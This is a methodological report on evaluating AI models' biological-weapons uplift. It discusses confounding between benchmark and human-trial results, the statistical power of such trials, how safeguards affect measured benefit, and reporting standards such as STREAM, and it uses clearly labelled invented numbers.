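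Part of the explanation is that a long protocol has many places to go wrong. With 5.8 failures out of 18, participants got each critical point right about 68% of the time. If the points were independent, the chance of getting all 18 right would be 0.68^18, or about 0.1%. With the 4.3 failures in the Mythos Preview trial, each point would be right about 76% of the time, and the chance would still be below 1%. An even chance of no critical failures would require getting each point right about 96% of the time.

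In practice the points aren't independent. A strong participant will do well on many of them, and so has a better chance than the one calculated here. But the calculation shows how a model can do very well on separate questions while its users still produce no workable protocol. It also shows why a modest rise in a benchmark score might eventually have a large effect, since the chance of a flawless protocol grows quickly as errors on each point become rare.

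The participants may also have failed to make full use of the model's knowledge, as the novices did in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. Anthropic could measure this by having the same model write protocols alone, with the same tools and deadline, and marking them with the same rubric. If those protocols contained as many failures as the participants' did, the model's own limits would be the main cause, whereas far fewer failures would mean that the problem was mainly how people used the model.

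### Group sizes, marking and changing rules

Anthropic calls text-based trials "substantially weaker proxies" for real situations, where success also depends on hands-on skill, access to materials and persistence. Opus 4 more than doubled the scores of people writing plans, but in the same year Hong and colleagues found no significant benefit in the laboratory.

The planning trial's groups were also very small, with 8 to 10 people in each, so two or three unusually able participants could have changed the ratio noticeably. Anthropic's written accounts of the protocol trials don't give group sizes, so readers can't calculate how precise the ratios of 1.82 and 1.97 are. One of the thresholds for Opus 4.5 was a ratio above 2, and 1.97 is surely too close to 2 for a small trial to show whether the true value is above the threshold.

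The other threshold was an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic consulted experts and lowered it to 1.8, which it considered a better guide to whether someone could use a protocol in practice. Mythos Preview's average of 4.3 would have met the old threshold but is far from meeting the new one. The change is reasonable because a protocol with four critical failures probably doesn't work. But the same result would have counted as an important warning sign in November 2025, so the number of failures is a better basis for comparing models than whether each one met its threshold.

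Anthropic also arranged the marking. It chose Deloitte, which designed the protocol trial and its rubric, marked the planning trial, and helped to develop the long virology tasks. Any particular views the firm's specialists hold about which steps matter most could influence both the benchmark and the human trial, making the two agree more closely than they would with separate designers. The creative biology trial was better in this respect, because several expert graders, including former government staff, marked the reports independently.

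Anthropic doesn't say in its descriptions whether Deloitte's markers knew which participants had used Claude. Hong and colleagues kept group assignments from the staff who judged their samples. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the control groups could see AI-written summaries in search results. If they could, the published ratios would understate the benefit of having Claude instead of no AI at all.

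A developer has a commercial interest in finding that its model is safe to release, and it decides what to publish. Anthropic withholds some thresholds and results as too sensitive, although it shares the full assessment with outside testing partners. It tightened the protections on Opus 4 after a result below its own limit, so its record doesn't suggest that it simply dismisses unfavorable results.

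## Separating the causes of a gap

In Anthropic's protocol trials, people did worse with Claude Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, but they also had one day less, so the trials can't show whether the model or the shorter time caused the gap. Statisticians call this confounding, which means that several conditions differ between two results and nobody can tell how much each one contributed to the difference.

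A gap between biology benchmark results and uplift trial results usually has several possible causes. The model variant, snapshot, safeguards, tools and prompts can all differ at once, and in a trial a person also has to ask the questions and use the answers. Collecting more results of the same kind doesn't separate these causes. If every benchmark run used a helpful-only model with tools and every trial used a public chatbot, ten more such trials would measure the gap more precisely but not explain it.

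### A worked example

The causes of a gap are easiest to separate when people and models answer the same questions, as in the trial by Zhang and colleagues. The table uses one question set and changes one thing in each row. All the numbers are invented, and refused questions count as wrong.

| System | Score | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model with tools | 0.60 | |
| Production model with tools | 0.48 | −0.12 |
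| Production model without tools | 0.36 | −0.12 |
| Older snapshot of the production model, without tools | 0.30 | −0.06 |
| People using that older snapshot | 0.20 | −0.10 |

The configuration accounts for 0.30 of the 0.40 gap between the first and last rows, and how people used the model accounts for the other 0.10. That 0.10 is a third of the score of the system they actually had. A reader who compared only the first and last rows could wrongly conclude that people's use of the model caused a two-thirds loss.

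These shares depend on the order of the steps. Suppose the tester removes the tools first, and the helpful-only model scores 0.42 without them. Removing the tools then lowers the score by 0.18 instead of 0.12, and switching to the production model lowers it by 0.06 instead of 0.12. This could happen if the production model mostly refuses questions that need tools, because without tools it would get many of those wrong even if it answered. Both orders are valid, because the safeguards lower the score more when the model has tools.

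The share of the gap due to human use can also depend on the system, and the table gives it only for the weakest one. If people using the first system scored 0.45, human use would account for 0.15 of the gap, and the configuration for 0.25 instead of 0.30. Separating the causes completely requires a result for every combination of the three settings, with and without people, which makes 16 results. The eight from models alone are easy to get, but the other eight each need a group of participants.

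Real scores show the same effect. In its system card for o3, OpenAI used an early version of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) in which the model picks a single right answer, and both o1 and o3 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, where the model must find every true statement, and o1 scored 35% and o3 44% (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025, *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*).

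o3 scored 15 points lower in the harder format than o1 did in the easier one. If the model is changed first, the score stays the same, and changing the format then lowers it by 15 points. If the format is changed first, the score falls by 24 points, and the newer model then raises it by nine. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores in the easier format may have reached a ceiling, which would hide o3's improvement. OpenAI's question set also differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not account for the whole 24-point drop.

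### Why laboratory results can't be subtracted

Subtraction is meaningful in the worked example because every row gives a share of the same questions. A wet-lab trial's completion rate is the share of people who complete a task, so the 39-point difference between a benchmark score of 44% and a completion rate of 5% doesn't measure anything.

A change in benchmark accuracy doesn't translate into a change in a trial's completion rate at a fixed rate. Suppose safeguards lower a model's benchmark accuracy by ten points. If most people fail because of poor technique at the bench, the completion rate might not change at all. If the lost answers all concern one design step that everyone has to get right, almost nobody would finish. Researchers therefore have to measure a setting's effect within the laboratory trial itself, as the difference in success between people who had one setting and people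 who had the other.

### How safeguards could produce a null result

Safeguards can also make a real benefit too small for a trial to detect. In another invented example, 10% of novices succeed with only the internet and 25% succeed with a model without safeguards, a gain of 15 percentage points. If safeguards remove 40% of that gain, it falls to nine points and 19% succeed.

Suppose the trial has 75 people in each arm, about as many as in the wet-lab trial by Hong and colleagues. The organisers claim a benefit only if a one-sided test gives a P value below 0.05. The table gives the power for each comparison, which is the probability of detecting the difference if it is real, calculated with a normal approximation.

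| Comparison | Success rates | Power with 75 per arm | People per arm for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet only and unguarded model | 10% and 25% | About 80% | About 75 |
| Internet only and guarded model | 10% and 19% | About 47% | About 190 |
| Guarded and unguarded model | 19% and 25% | About 22% | About 590 |

A trial of the model with safeguards would have slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting the benefit, even though the model nearly doubles the success rate. If the trial missed it, readers might conclude that the model knows too little biology to help, although a trial of the same model without safeguards would have had an 80% chance of producing a significant result.

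This is a more serious possibility for future trials of the public product than for the wet-lab trial, which ran with classifiers off.

### Rerunning the benchmark

The easiest way to remove a difference is to rerun the benchmark on the trial's exact configuration, which takes computing time and some staff time but no participants. In the first invented example, this would give the score of 0.30 directly and leave only the last 0.10 to explain. The main ethical duty is to keep hazardous questions and answers secure.

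Getting access is the harder part, because outsiders need the developer's permission and may be unable to test the model snapshot once the developer withdraws it. If participants could choose between models, as in the wet-lab trial, the testers would have to run each model and weight its score by how much participants used it.

No published trial appears to include a benchmark run on exactly the system its participants had. Zhang and colleagues came closest, but their participants had more tools and more attempts than the models tested alone.

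### Replaying the participants' messages

Researchers can also send the messages from a finished trial to another model variant and compare the answers. Anthropic did something similar when it ran its classifiers over the prompts from an internal trial. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models avoid several of the wet-lab trial's errors, which suggests that such comparisons could reveal a lot.

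Checking the new answers takes much more work than generating them. Hong and colleagues report that participants in the wet-lab trial's model group each sent an average of 23 prompts a day. If all 77 attended about 37 sessions, the trial average, they sent roughly 65,000 prompts in total. The organiser who wrote for METR says that finding the wrong advice in hundreds of pages of records is an unsolved problem in running such trials. Researchers could reduce the work by checking a random sample. A sample of 400 prompts would let them estimate one variant's refusal rate to within about five percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if many of the prompts came from the same few people.

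Replaying works best for the first message in a conversation. If another variant gives a different first answer, the participant's second message may no longer make sense as a reply. Researchers can keep the original conversation and replace only the last answer, but that won't show what the participant would have done next.

Participants also need to have agreed to let researchers reuse their messages. Sending sensitive messages to a helpful-only model creates new hazardous text, so only organisations that can store it safely should do so.

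### Adding an arm with different safeguards

Only a trial can show how much safeguards change what people achieve. Organisers would randomly assign participants to use a model with safeguards, the same model without them, or only the internet. Anthropic's small preliminary trial is the closest example, as some participants used a model with weakened safeguards and others used one with none. OpenAI's GPT-4 trial also used two model variants, but the variant was confounded with participants' expertise.

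Cost is a serious obstacle. In the invented example, reliably detecting the difference between 19% and 25% would take about 590 people per arm, nearly eight times as many as in the first comparison. At the wet-lab trial's average cost of about $12,400 per person, the two arms with models would cost almost $15 million. The real figure would be lower, because METR reports that most of the costs were fixed. METR also considers it straightforward to add another model once participants have been recruited, but that means giving the same people more models, and a separate arm needs new people.

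For safety, trials use harmless stand-ins for dangerous laboratory work, and a model with safeguards may answer every question about a harmless task. The arms with and without safeguards would then get the same help, and the trial would show no effect of safeguards. Written planning tasks can cover subjects that trigger the safeguards, but they don't test laboratory skill and can produce hazardous documents. McCaslin and colleagues recommend submitting study plans to an ethics board and consulting an expert advisory board while planning and running the study.

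A written trial seems the better place to start. More people are likely to succeed in one arm and fail in the other, so a smaller trial can detect the difference.

### Freezing the snapshot

New models often come out during a long trial. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, a 2026 workshop paper, lists model updates among the threats to a trial's validity and suggests keeping the model version fixed. The paper also points to existing medical guidance. CONSORT-AI, a 2020 extension of the standard checklist for clinical trials, covers the version of the algorithm and the policy for updating it.

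Freezing the model version costs little money if the developer agrees to keep the old model running. It also raises few ethical problems, but the model may be outdated by the time the results appear. Hong and colleagues instead gave participants each new model when it came out.

When organisers allow model updates, they can compare results before and after each release date. Improvement in the model group alone isn't good evidence that an update helped, because participants also become more practised. A fairer test is whether the gap between the model group and the internet group widens after the release. This would have been difficult in the wet-lab trial, because participants chose what to work on, tasks opened at different times, and some tasks required success in an earlier one. Hong and colleagues say they therefore can't cleanly separate the effect of the models from the effect of timing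 on any single task.

Organisers could do better by randomly choosing which half of the model group gets the new model first. Everyone in the group would then have had the same amount of practice when that half switched.

The organiser writing for METR proposes running trials about twice a year, to check whether the benchmarks used between trials are still a good guide. If decision-makers needed constant evidence, a continuous trial could recruit new participants as new models came out. Each model would need its own internet-only group recruited at the same time, because novices may become better at finding help online, with or without a chatbot.

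### What reporting standards require

Even a well-designed comparison is of little use if readers don't know which configuration the testers used. STREAM (ChemBio), published by McCaslin and colleagues in August 2025, is the most detailed standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks. It has 28 criteria, revised after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. A system card earns one point for each criterion it fully meets and half a point for each it meets only at the minimum level. Five of the criteria matter most for separating the causes of a gap.

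| Subject | Minimum | Additional requirement for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Which tested versions match the released model, and which had reduced safeguards | An estimate of the difference in capability if the developer tested only other versions |
| Safeguards | Which types were active | Which ones each tested version had, and how far refusals affected the result |
| Elicitation | Prompting, sampling and tools | Detailed methods, including limits on time or tokens |
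| Other test conditions | Results with different safeguards or tools, or a statement that there are none | Summary statistics, or a reason for not running such tests |
| Human comparison | Human scores | Uncertainty, and any differences between the human test and the model's test |

The fourth criterion reduces confounding the most, since developers who meet it publish the intermediate steps between two configurations. But they can meet it without changing one thing at a time. In STREAM's hypothetical example of good reporting, a model scores 47.3% at first and 52.6% with extra software around it. The score then rises to 63.7% when the model gets more computing resources and the reported figure changes from the average of five runs to the best of five. A reader can't tell how much of the last 11.1 points comes from the resources and how much from picking the best run.

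Developers may leave out details that could help someone cause harm. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that developers share such details with an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, and publish that body's statement about them.

STREAM also draws on earlier guidance. It cites the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, on how to redact sensitive test questions while still showing readers what a test involves. RAND's 2025 checklist covers prompting techniques, computing budgets and comparison scores, and the UK AI Security Institute has issued guidelines on elicitation. McCaslin and colleagues think neither covers the whole evaluation in a form that developers can easily use in a system card.

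The first version of STREAM doesn't fully cover uplift trials, but an appendix, based on interviews with people who have run them, provisionally recommends that organisers state which models participants had, whether safeguards were on, what extra tools and training people received, and how much experience with AI they already had. The training can confound the results. If only the model group takes a course on using chatbots, its members may pick up some biology there, and the effect of that learning would look like an effect of the model. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem by training everyone before assigning them to groups.

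The 2026 workshop paper is meant to fill this gap with 33 guidelines for randomised trials of AI systems. It treats each trial as evidence about one specific configuration, not about AI in general. It also shows that the word "uplift" causes confusion. RAND uses it for any improvement in human performance from access to AI, whereas OpenAI has used it for changes in performance between model versions, with no human user involved.

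*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends a significance threshold of 0.005 for new causal claims, one-tenth of the 0.05 used in the invented trial. This would be hard to follow in a laboratory, because a trial with 75 people per arm, using a one-sided test at that threshold, would detect even the rise from 10% to 25% only about 46% of the time.

Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies, so researchers should concentrate on describing how AI changes what people do. In studies of the size researchers can afford, detailed records are probably more useful than a strict threshold for separating the causes of a gap, as long as the records show which system gave each answer.

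### How well system cards comply

In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* (2025), Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues reviewed leading developers' disclosures and found that companies rarely tested models both with and without safeguards. They argue that either result can mislead on its own, and that companies should have to disclose both to approved government bodies. Publishing both results would give readers the first step in the worked example, the drop from 0.60 to 0.48.

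Reed and colleagues used STREAM to audit the spring 2025 system cards for o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of the three reviewers graded each test separately, and then all three settled any disagreements. They also asked the companies for comments.

Of the 23 criteria in the overall comparison, 16 were at least partly met by one or more cards, and eight of those were fully met by at least one. No card met the other seven, which included a full account of elicitation, so outsiders couldn't reproduce the prompts and tools behind any of the scores. Reporting on individual tests was much less complete. For its best-reported test, the o3 card at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, the Opus 4 card 11 of 23 and the Gemini card 5 of 19.

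The audit is a little harsh on the developers, since all three cards came out before STREAM. The auditors also helped write the standard, and they acknowledge that others might grade some items differently. The cards they chose were among the most detailed at the time, so typical reporting was probably worse. Their impression is that system cards have become more detailed over the years.

Descriptions of the configuration are also uneven in uplift trials, which Reed and colleagues didn't assess. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) includes a table of human trials published since 2023, with columns for sample size, design, statistical methods and models, but none for safeguards or tools. Readers have to check the original studies to find out whether safeguards were on, and several of those studies don't include this information.
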